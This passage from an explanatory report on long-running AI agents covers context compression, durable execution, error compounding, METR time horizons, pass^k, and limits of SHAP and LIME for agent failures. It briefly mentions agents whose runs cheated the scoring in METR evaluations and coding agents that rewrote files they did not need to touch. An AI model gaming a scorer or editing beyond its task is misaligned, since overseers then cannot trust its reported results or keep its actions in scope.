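The harness has to send the whole conversation at every step because the model keeps nothing between calls. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), the model receives 200,000 tokens at step 100 and about 10 million over all 100 steps. Model providers can save computation by reusing work on text that has not changed, but every model still has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take at once.

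A guide from Anthropic covers three ways to save space. The harness can delete old tool results, which often take up a lot of room and which the agent can fetch again. The agent can write notes to files outside the context and read them back when needed. And the harness can replace old history with a summary, a step that developers call compaction or compression. If z is the context after the latest action and observation, and B is the budget in tokens, the next context is

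- z, if length(z) ≤ B
- C(z), if length(z) > B

where C is usually a language model with instructions about what to preserve. From then on, the summary replaces the old history in the model's context, and the next compression starts from that summary.

Compression could have made the airline agent's mistake harder to correct. If the harness had compressed the history after step 3, the summary might have kept the false note and dropped the booking record that contradicted it. The full trace would still contain the record, so a later reader might wonder why the model ignored the record, without realizing that the model no longer had it. To explain a step, we need to know exactly what text the model received at that step, which can differ from the full history of the run.

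Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how a new summary affects an agent's next actions. They used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, with one model, MiniMax-M3, as both agent and summarizer. At each of 590 compression points, they recreated the state of the apps and let the agent continue for up to five actions. Of the 4,640 continuations, some started from the new summary and others from the context it had replaced, which, after the first compression, included an earlier summary.

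With the new summary, the agent's first action ran into an error in about 11 more cases out of every 100. From the second action on, the agent also repeated more tool calls. We would expect both effects if the agent had lost track of where it was and had to look things up again. It can do that in AppWorld because the apps keep their data. An agent that couldn't might do worse.

Losing facts was probably only part of the problem. On AppWorld, deleting the oldest history worked about as well as summarizing it at budgets of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Summarizing was clearly better only at the tightest budget, where the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. Deletion keeps the most recent events word for word, and these seem to matter a lot for choosing the next action. In another experiment, Min and colleagues measured how much the agent's next actions differed from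 those it chose with the full history, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.149 when the latest events stayed word for word, 0.233 when they were included only in the summary, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, summarizing the latest events preserved only about 40% of the benefit of keeping them word for word.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that Min and colleagues recreated the state at each of the 590 points by repeating the recorded actions, but did not measure whether the result matched the original. A mismatch that affected both kinds of continuation alike should mostly add noise to the averages, though it would weaken a claim about any single point. The experiment also covers only one benchmark and one model, and its tight budgets are far below the roughly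 one million tokens that MiniMax-M3 can take.

In a follow-up, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents continue to the end of the task. For each of 197 compressions, they ran the agent nine times with the summary and nine times without it, with further compression turned off. Most of the summaries (151) made the rest of the run longer, but only 12 added more than five steps. Only 11 lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points, such as from 8 successes in 9 runs to 3 in 9.

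A run's final outcome was a poor guide to which compressions did harm. In failed runs, 43 of 67 compressions made no difference to the chance of success, while in successful runs, 27 of 130 lowered that chance. Training has the same problem, since a single result has to be used to judge many separate events.

Min and colleagues then used the harmful cases to rewrite the instructions for summaries. On AppWorld, the success rate rose from 78.6% to 84.7%, about the same as the 84.1% without compression. On the retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*, it rose from 74.2% to 80.8% but stayed below the 85.8% without compression. Much of the performance lost to compression therefore seems to be due to poor instructions rather than the shortening itself. Another approach is to train the agent. SUPO, for example, uses reinforcement learning to improve summaries and tool use together.

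### Runs that last for weeks

An agent can also be long-running because it spends most of its time waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It gets quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. During that time, the computer running the harness may restart, a message may arrive twice, or the supplier may raise the price. A larger context window would not help with a restart, because the harness would lose the context along with everything else in its working memory.

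Developers have traditionally written their own code to save progress and retry failed steps, but *Temporal and Durable Execution for AI Agents* (Software Engineering Daily, 2026) notes that such code is often brittle. Durable execution is a more systematic solution in which the software that runs the agent records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program starts again from the beginning but skips the completed steps and takes their results from the record. The record must also include the model's outputs, because calling the model again might produce a different answer that the rest of the record would not fit.

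The record can't prevent every repeated action, because a crash can happen after an action but before the harness records it. *Replayable Agents Need Checkpoints, Not Just Context* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of a timeout after a payment service has accepted a request. The harness receives no confirmation and tries again, so the customer may pay twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to the request. If the payment service receives the same label again, it returns the earlier result without charging the customer again.

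The harness should create the label, or idempotency key, before it sends the request, and base it on the run and the step. A key based on the model's wording would change if the model phrased the request differently the second time. The method works only if the receiving service supports it, and it doesn't check whether the action is a good one. A key would have stopped the airline agent from cancelling the same ticket again, but it would not have prevented the first cancellation.

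*Durable Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends that, before building an agent, developers work out which of its actions can be reversed. A task that an agent opened by mistake in a project tracker is easy to close, but a discount is only partly reversible, and a message to a customer can't be unsent. For actions that are hard to undo, a developer may want the agent to wait for a person's approval.

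Waiting for approval is complicated because the person may take days to answer. According to *Why Long-Running AI Agents Break in Production* (tianpan.co, 2025), the harness has to save enough information to resume later and free the computer for other work, but many background-job systems are designed for jobs that either finish or fail. The situation may also change in the meantime. If the manager approves a price on Monday and the supplier raises it on Tuesday, the harness or the agent needs to check the price again before placing the order.

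### Agents that call other agents

An agent can hand part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. For the main agent, this can work like any other tool call. It sends a description of the subtask, the harness starts a second loop with a separate context, and the subagent's final report comes back as the result. Both agents can use the same model. A subagent can read 50 files and return one paragraph, which saves space in the main agent's context. But as with a summary, the main agent receives the report without the evidence behind it. If a subagent had read the airline's booking record and reported that the fare allowed changes, the main agent's context would have contained nothing to contradict it.

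Developers can also use separate agents to check each other's work. InfoQ (2026) describes a harness from Anthropic for building software over several hours, in which one agent plans, another writes the code and a third evaluates it. Each agent starts with a fresh context and a structured handover document, because compressed histories can make models overly cautious as they approach their context limit. An evaluator needs the right evidence to catch a mistake. In the airline example, it would need the booking record, not just the first agent's notes.

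## What happens to reliability as runs get longer?

A longer run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. The simplest estimate of the effect assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps don't influence one another, and that a single error ruins the run. The probability that all n steps succeed is then

P(success) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

With p = 0.99, an 8-step run like the airline agent's succeeds about 92% of the time, but a 100-step run succeeds only about 37% of the time. With p = 0.999, the 100-step run succeeds about 90% of the time.

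To find the length at which success falls to half, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This gives about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999. A single-step test would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the agent could handle tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

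Agents can also repair errors. Suppose an agent with p = 0.99 catches and fixes 80% of its mistakes. Its effective success rate per step becomes 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.998, so it completes 100 steps successfully about 82% of the time, and its chance of success falls to 50% at about 346 steps. Fixing 80% of errors has the same effect as making 80% fewer, provided the errors can still be fixed. The airline agent could have fixed its error until it cancelled the ticket.

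### Does the error rate stay constant?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

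The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. The decline may have been due to the growing context or to the models imitating the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length did some harm by itself. Adding errors lowered it further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

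Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. The result is encouraging, since many current agents use reasoning models, but an agent often has to rely on its own earlier work. The airline agent, for example, would have lost track of the task if it had ignored its notes altogether.

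Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models without reasoning completed no more than six. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025. Adding numbers is also much more uniform than real work, so the result shows that long error-free sequences are possible but doesn't predict how well an agent will do in a software project.

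Rahman and colleagues found that errors in real runs tend to cluster. If a step's chance of error depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, their figures for software agents would mean that about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about 37% of 20-step runs would be free of errors. With the clustering, about 54% would be, because many of the errors fall in runs that already contain one. Estimating an agent's chance of an error-free run from its average accuracy per step can therefore give too low a figure.

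Clustered errors are harmful when errors are repairable, because an agent that keeps making new ones after the first is less likely to recover. If one error always ruined a run, later errors would make no difference.

### Building on earlier mistakes

Mistakes can also remain in the files an agent works on, where a fresh context won't remove them. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *ChainSWE* by giving coding agents the same bugs from two starting points. They collected 100 chains of real bug reports from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains contained three bugs, with fixes that touched some of the same code. In one condition, the researchers applied the correct fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent began. In the other, the agent continued from the code it had left behind. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, the success rate per bug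 was 58.9% when agents started from the correct fixes and 36.5% when they continued from their own code.

The results for GPT-5.5 show where the loss occurs (success in percent, chains of three bugs):

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| Agent's own earlier changes | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |

GPT-5.5 did better on the later bugs when it started from correct code and worse when it had to build on its own changes, so the bugs themselves were no harder. Some agents rewrote files they didn't need to touch. More often, an agent fixed only the part that the bug report mentioned and left out related changes that a later fix depended on. Where Jin and colleagues could trace the problem to a single shared file, such omissions outnumbered excessive edits by about nine to one.

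Giving the agents their earlier conversations barely raised average success, which was 36.9% with the conversations included. GPT-5.5 was an exception, rising from 42.2% to 46.8%. Summarizing the history lowered success. On the third bug, agents that continued from their own code succeeded 27.7% of the time with the full history and 20.6% with summaries.

Part of this loss may come from the test itself. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some later bugs had hidden requirements that no agent could have inferred from the earlier reports. They also attribute 318 of 663 later failures (48%) to the inherited code, because the same agent solved the same bug when it started from correct code. Some of these failures could be chance, since an agent that solves a bug once may fail the next time. The overall drop is harder to dismiss, because success on the first bug was almost identical in the two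 conditions.

The share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. If each fix succeeded independently 36.5% of the time, only about 5% of three-bug chains would be fully correct. Successes evidently cluster too, partly because some chains are easier and partly because a good fix leaves a sound basis for the next one. The formula pⁿ doesn't account for the main problem here, which is that a bad fix spoils later work.

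In *SWE-Chain* (2026), a similar benchmark, agents upgrade software packages through a series of releases and carry their own changes forward. Across nine combinations of models and settings, they met 44.8% of the requirements on average.

### What is a time horizon?

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents, because one agent may need 20 steps for a task that takes another agent 200. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

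To measure it, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates. It runs the agent six times on each task, checks for runs that cheated the scoring, and fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

Here t is the human time, T50 is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. When t equals T50, the formula gives one half.

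A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon doesn't cover all 12-hour jobs, because the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and security, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are those of people new to a project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code. The length also has to come from work that can't easily be split up, so METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

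Time horizons have grown so fast that METR has trouble measuring them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

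In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

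The trend is more dependable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR (2026) also reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The choice of tasks also matters. METR (2026) acknowledged that enlarging its task collection in January had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

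In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while longer ones get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Do long tasks fail through many small errors?

METR's data look at first like support for the simple formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated each minute of human time as a step with the same chance of failure, known as a constant hazard rate. Success then follows

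P(t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

and the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 50% becomes 25%. The formula predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is close given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents don't recover well from mistakes.

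Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers a different explanation, in which a longer task is more likely to contain one very hard part. In Hilton's model, nM random numbers are drawn for the AI and nT for the task, and the AI succeeds if the largest number is one of its own. Every number is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability of success is nM / (nM + nT). If nT is proportional to the time a human takes, this is METR's curve with β = 1. The fitted values of β for AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, so Hilton's model also fits reasonably well.

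The two explanations call for different remedies. Better checking would help an agent that fails through many small slips. If an agent fails because it can't do the hardest part, checking may reveal the failure but won't give it the missing skill. Success rates alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart, and real tasks probably involve both, as Ord noted in reply to Hilton.

Hamilton (2026) then tested whether the hazard rate is really constant, using a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

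P(t) = 0.5^((t / T50)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. This result convinced Ord to abandon the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

That title claims a little more than the data show. METR's results compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks. They don't show when in a run an agent failed. Ord had already pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make the failure rate appear to fall even if it were constant within each task, because the easier tasks would account for most of the successes at long lengths. So the finding doesn't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it proceeds.

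The choice of curve makes a large difference for anyone who needs high reliability. The table applies the three formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, using k = 0.6 and β = 1. The middle columns give the longest task, in human time, that the agent should complete with the stated reliability.

| Curve | 80% | 90% | 99% | Success on a 24-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes | 25% |
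| Weibull | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 37 seconds | 35% |
| METR's logistic curve | 3 hours | 1.3 hours | 7 minutes | 33% |

The Weibull and logistic curves give nearly the same result for a 24-hour task but differ by a factor of about 12 at 99% reliability. The data don't show which is right, since in Hamilton's comparison the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and the logistic curve for seven. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Testing an agent on bookings is a better way to find out whether it will fail once in a hundred bookings than extrapolating from its 50% horizon.

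### A sudden drop

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks to see where agents break down. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They either added steps that even an ideal agent would need or joined several tasks into one. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so a simple task stays short even if an agent takes 50 actions on it.

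Across more than 3,100 runs with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, success generally held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on web tasks, and later on operating-system and database tasks. This pattern doesn't fit a constant p, because pⁿ falls fastest over the first few steps. It also differs from METR's data, where the hazard seems to fall with length. A likely reason is that joining subtasks adds dependencies as well as steps, so each added subtask can make the rest of the task harder. No single curve is likely to describe all agents and tasks.

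Wang, Bai and colleagues also had a language model sort the failures into seven categories, including planning errors, lost memory, and forgetting an instruction that was still in the context. They conclude that planning and memory problems dominate as tasks grow, and that larger models alone won't solve them. The language model's labels closely matched one person's on 40 runs (κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although two human experts agreed less closely with each other (κ = 0.61). Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that all these labels come from reading completed runs. Nobody removed the supposed cause and let the agent continue, so the labels may describe things that accompanied a failure but didn't cause it.

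### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate also hides whether an agent can repeat its successes. *τ-bench*, the customer-service test, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If pi is the agent's chance of success on task i, then

pass^k = average of (pi)^k over all tasks

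Two hypothetical airline agents each succeed 50% of the time. One handles half of the request types perfectly and always fails on the rest, so its pass^8 is 50%. The other has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the request, so its pass^8 is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. The airline could use the first agent for the requests it handles well and send the others to staff, but there is no type of request that the second agent handles reliably.

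Coding tests often use the similarly named pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. With k = 8, the inconsistent agent scores 99.6% and the consistent one still scores 50%. This measure suits tasks where a program can check every attempt and keep a good one, but if one attempt loses a customer's ticket, seven successful attempts elsewhere don't help that customer.

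In *τ-bench*'s original 2024 experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If it had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them all eight times. Real agents therefore fall between the two imaginary ones. METR found the same pattern with a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

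Repeated runs also help explain failures. If an agent succeeds on some runs and fails on others, a developer can compare a successful run with a failed one and look for where they diverged. If the agent always fails, there is no successful run to compare, and the cause is more likely to be a missing ability or a fault in the task.

### How well do agents do on paid work?

Despite these ways to fail, agents have improved rapidly on long tasks. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

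Under the constant-hazard formula, raising the success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% on projects of the same length would require cutting the rate of fatal errors only about fourfold (ln 0.025 / ln 0.413 ≈ 4.2). This is only a rough illustration, because freelance projects can also fail when the work is mediocre throughout. But it shows how a moderate improvement at each step can turn an agent that almost always fails into one that often succeeds, even though most of its projects still fail.

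## Which assumptions of standard explanation methods fail for agents?

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanation can all treat a model as a closed box. They change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs. This works well for the job classifier, but it relies on assumptions that often fail for agents. Developers can work around most of these failures, usually by running the agent many more times.

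### How the methods explain one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". LIME explains a prediction by fitting a much simpler model that only has to be accurate for similar inputs. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with some words deleted at random.
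2. Run the original model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, with more weight for copies closer to the original.
4. Find the weighted sum of a few words that best reproduces the model's outputs.

If f is the original model and g the simple one, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x, πx is the weighting by closeness, and Ω penalizes complicated explanations.

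In one of the paper's examples, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME revealed that the classifier relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", a problem that was not apparent from its accuracy. Of the training examples that contained "Posting", 99% were in the atheism class.

Suppose an advert seeks somebody to support accounting software, and the job classifier gives these probabilities that the job is in IT (the figures are invented):

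| Words left in the advert | Probability of an IT job |
|---|---|
| Neither "software" nor "accounting" | 0.30 |
| "software" only | 0.80 |
| "accounting" only | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.50 |

If LIME gives the full advert a weight of 1, the adverts with one word missing 0.5 and the advert with both missing 0.25, the best fit is

g = 0.344 + 0.433 × software − 0.267 × accounting

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For the full advert this comes to 0.51, slightly above the classifier's 0.50.

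SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, produces scores that add up exactly to the change in the model's output. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. SHAP adds the advert's words one at a time, and each word's score is its average effect over all possible orders. Adding "software" first raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.80, and adding it second raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, so its score is the average of +0.50 and +0.40, or +0.45. For "accounting", the effects are −0.20 and −0.30, so its score is −0.25. The two scores sum to +0.20, the difference between the starting value of 0.30 and the output of 0.50.

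For n parts, the score of part i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of parts that leaves out i. |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the output when only those parts are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Most models can't accept an input with missing values, so SHAP estimates v(S) by filling the gaps with values from other examples and averaging the outputs. Different ways of filling the gaps lead to different scores. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that one prediction can have many Shapley values, depending on how a method uses the model, the data and the context.

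A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Their definition requires all other variables to stay constant. They favour small changes and suggest offering several alternatives because people can change some of their circumstances more easily than others. In the job advert, deleting "accounting" would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.80.

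### There is a single output to explain

The job classifier produces one probability, but the airline agent took eight steps, so a developer must first decide which output to explain. The developer could choose a single action and explain, for instance, the probability that the model calls the cancellation tool at step 6. Suppose that probability is 0.02 with neither the note nor the customer's consent, 0.20 with the note alone, 0.06 with consent alone and 0.90 with both. The Shapley values are then 0.51 for the note and 0.37 for consent. This explains step 6 correctly, since the agent cancelled mainly because of a note that described the fare as changeable.

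An agent's action needs careful definition because a model can express the same decision in many different words, and a method that scores exact wording would count a rephrased message as a different output. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes counterfactuals about high-level features of an action, such as what it is meant to achieve. The problem is smaller for tool calls, since the tool's name and inputs already identify the action. Chaduvula and colleagues add that an explanation of one step should include the other actions available to the agent, because people want to know why it chose this one.

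The other choice is to explain the outcome of the whole run, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. LIME and SHAP can use that output, but every altered copy requires a complete run. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies to explain a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. If an agent's run takes five minutes, 5,000 runs one after another take over 17 days.

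### The input comes from outside

The job advert came from outside the classifier, but the airline agent wrote the note itself. The score of 0.51 measures only how much the note influenced the cancellation, not whether the agent was right at step 3. If the fare had really allowed changes, the same note would probably have received a similar score.

A developer can then treat the note as an output and explain step 3 in the same way. The explanation might show that the policy's line about other fares, which do allow changes, made the false note more likely. That would be useful, but the developer has to know to examine step 3, and a run with hundreds of steps may contain many notes, summaries and tool results to trace. Comparing the note with the booking record would find the error more directly.

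Counterfactual explanations have a related problem when they change one step and hold everything else constant. If the note had said that the fare allowed no changes, the agent would probably not have searched for a new flight or asked for the customer's consent. Changing only the note therefore creates a history in which the agent recorded that the fare allowed no changes and then obtained consent to change it anyway. This history can still fairly test step 6, since it shows whether the model would cancel despite its own note, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had written a correct note.

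To find that out, the developer has to change the note and let everything after it change too. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) takes this approach to a user's request. Its agent turns the request into an action, receives measurements from its environment and writes a report. The goal is to estimate the report the user would have received for a different request under the same conditions, allowing the agent's action and its consequences to differ. This is a sensible replacement for Wachter and colleagues' requirement, although it is much harder to satisfy over many steps.

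### Parts can be removed

LIME and SHAP both depend on removing or replacing parts of the input. An advert is usually still readable with a word missing, but some parts of an agent's context depend on each other. A tool result makes little sense without the request that produced it, and a harness may reject a conversation that contains only one of them. Lundberg and Lee's usual shortcut for SHAP also suits agents poorly. It assumes that parts vary independently, so it could combine one customer's booking with the notes about another's. Developers can avoid the worst of these problems by removing larger units, such as a request together with its result.

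Agents can also compensate for missing information. If a developer deletes the booking record before step 3 and lets the run continue, the agent may look up the booking again and finish as before. The record would then get a score near zero even though the agent needs the information in it. That score is accurate for the deleted copy of the record, but a developer could easily conclude that the booking data didn't matter.

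Scoring each part of an input separately can miss the cause of a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, which LIME can't explain by the presence or absence of image patches. In the airline run, the booking record was correct and the note would have been fine for another fare. The error was that they contradicted each other, and separate scores for the two texts don't show that.

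### Do dependent components defeat Shapley values?

Zhu and colleagues make a stronger objection to removal. They consider an agent whose perception, planning, reasoning and tool use form a pipeline in which each component needs the one before it. They argue that most subsets of these components are "either undefined or trivially unsuccessful" and that performance is multiplicative, so SHAP cannot meaningfully assign credit.

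This confuses two problems. The Shapley formula requires only a number for every subset, and if the number measures success, a subset that can't complete the task simply gets 0. Take three components that are all necessary. The value v is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. A component makes a difference only if it joins last, which happens in two of the six possible orders, so each one receives

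φ = 2/6 × (1 − 0) = 1/3

The scores add up to 1 and treat identical roles equally. Removing one component at a time would be more misleading, because each removal lowers success by 1 and the three effects add up to 3. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses a two-part version of this case to show that one-at-a-time removal can produce scores that don't add up to the total.

The one-third scores are valid, but they would not help anyone find a fault. Suppose perception and planning each work 90% of the time and tool use only 50%, so that the agent succeeds in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 40.5% of runs. If removing any component reduces success to zero, each still gets a third of the total, or 0.135, even though tool use causes most of the failures.

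A different value function gives a much more useful answer. Instead of removing components, imagine replacing them with perfect versions, and let v(S) be the success rate when the components in S have been upgraded:

| Component | Works | Score from removal | Score from upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 90% | 0.135 | 0.07 |
| Planning | 90% | 0.135 | 0.07 |
| Tool use | 50% | 0.135 | 0.45 |

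Tool use now stands out. Both columns use the same formula, and the components are equally dependent on one another in each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that SHAP's scores are unique only after someone has chosen the value function, and that this choice has its own consequences.

Developers can swap in better or worse components, though no perfect ones exist. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a small model, Llama3-8b-instruct, in all four roles and replaced it with the model under test in every possible combination. Each of the 16 combinations had all four components, so each could attempt the tasks.

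Real components may also be less dependent on one another than Zhu and colleagues suggest. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 subsets of five components added to a language model on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. Tool use had by far the highest Shapley value, at +0.177 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. Structured reasoning got +0.028, self-reflection +0.004, memory −0.016 and planning −0.029. The effects were mostly additive, since adding up a fixed effect for each component explained about 92% of the variation between subsets.

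That result comes from a model with 8 billion parameters and runs of at most four steps. The additions were also optional, and many were just instructions in the prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues describe components that an agent can't do without. The experiment therefore shows that some agents have mostly additive components, but not that all do. The negative score for planning does give developers a reason to leave that instruction out, but this depends on the model, because the additions made almost no difference with Claude Haiku 4.5.

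Strict dependence between agents can even reduce the computation needed for Shapley values. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a stock-trading system with three analyst agents, three agents that form a market outlook and one trader. Each layer depends on the layer before it. A subset without the trader, or without a path from an analyst to the trader, can't produce a trade, so it gets a value of 0 and doesn't need to run. This left 49 of the 128 subsets to run. Skipping the rest, and reusing outputs whenever an agent received the same inputs, cut model calls from 448 to 73 and gave the same scores. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues for defining the value on the workflow's structure.

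Zhu and colleagues are therefore wrong that dependence prevents Shapley values from assigning credit, but they are right that the credit may be useless for diagnosis. For example, if a developer scored the airline agent's tools by removing them, the cancellation tool would probably get a strongly negative score, because the customer keeps the flight whenever the agent can't cancel it. That score would be a good reason to require approval for cancellations, but it wouldn't lead the developer to the misread fare at step 3.

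### The same input gives the same output

Shapley scores add up to the total change because the value of each partial subset is added in some scores and subtracted in others, so it cancels out. The value doesn't cancel if it changes between uses. Suppose a language model labels the accounting-software advert, and its estimate with "software" alone is 0.80 the first time and 0.70 the second. If the score for "software" uses 0.80 and the score for "accounting" uses 0.70, the scores are +0.45 and −0.20, which add up to +0.25 instead of the actual change of +0.20.

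Naudot and colleagues analyse this problem for language models that choose their words partly at random. One remedy is to store the first output for each subset and reuse it. The scores then add up again, and the method needs fewer model calls, but users may think the model is more predictable than it is. Another remedy is to run each subset several times and average the results, which reduces the noise but requires more model calls.

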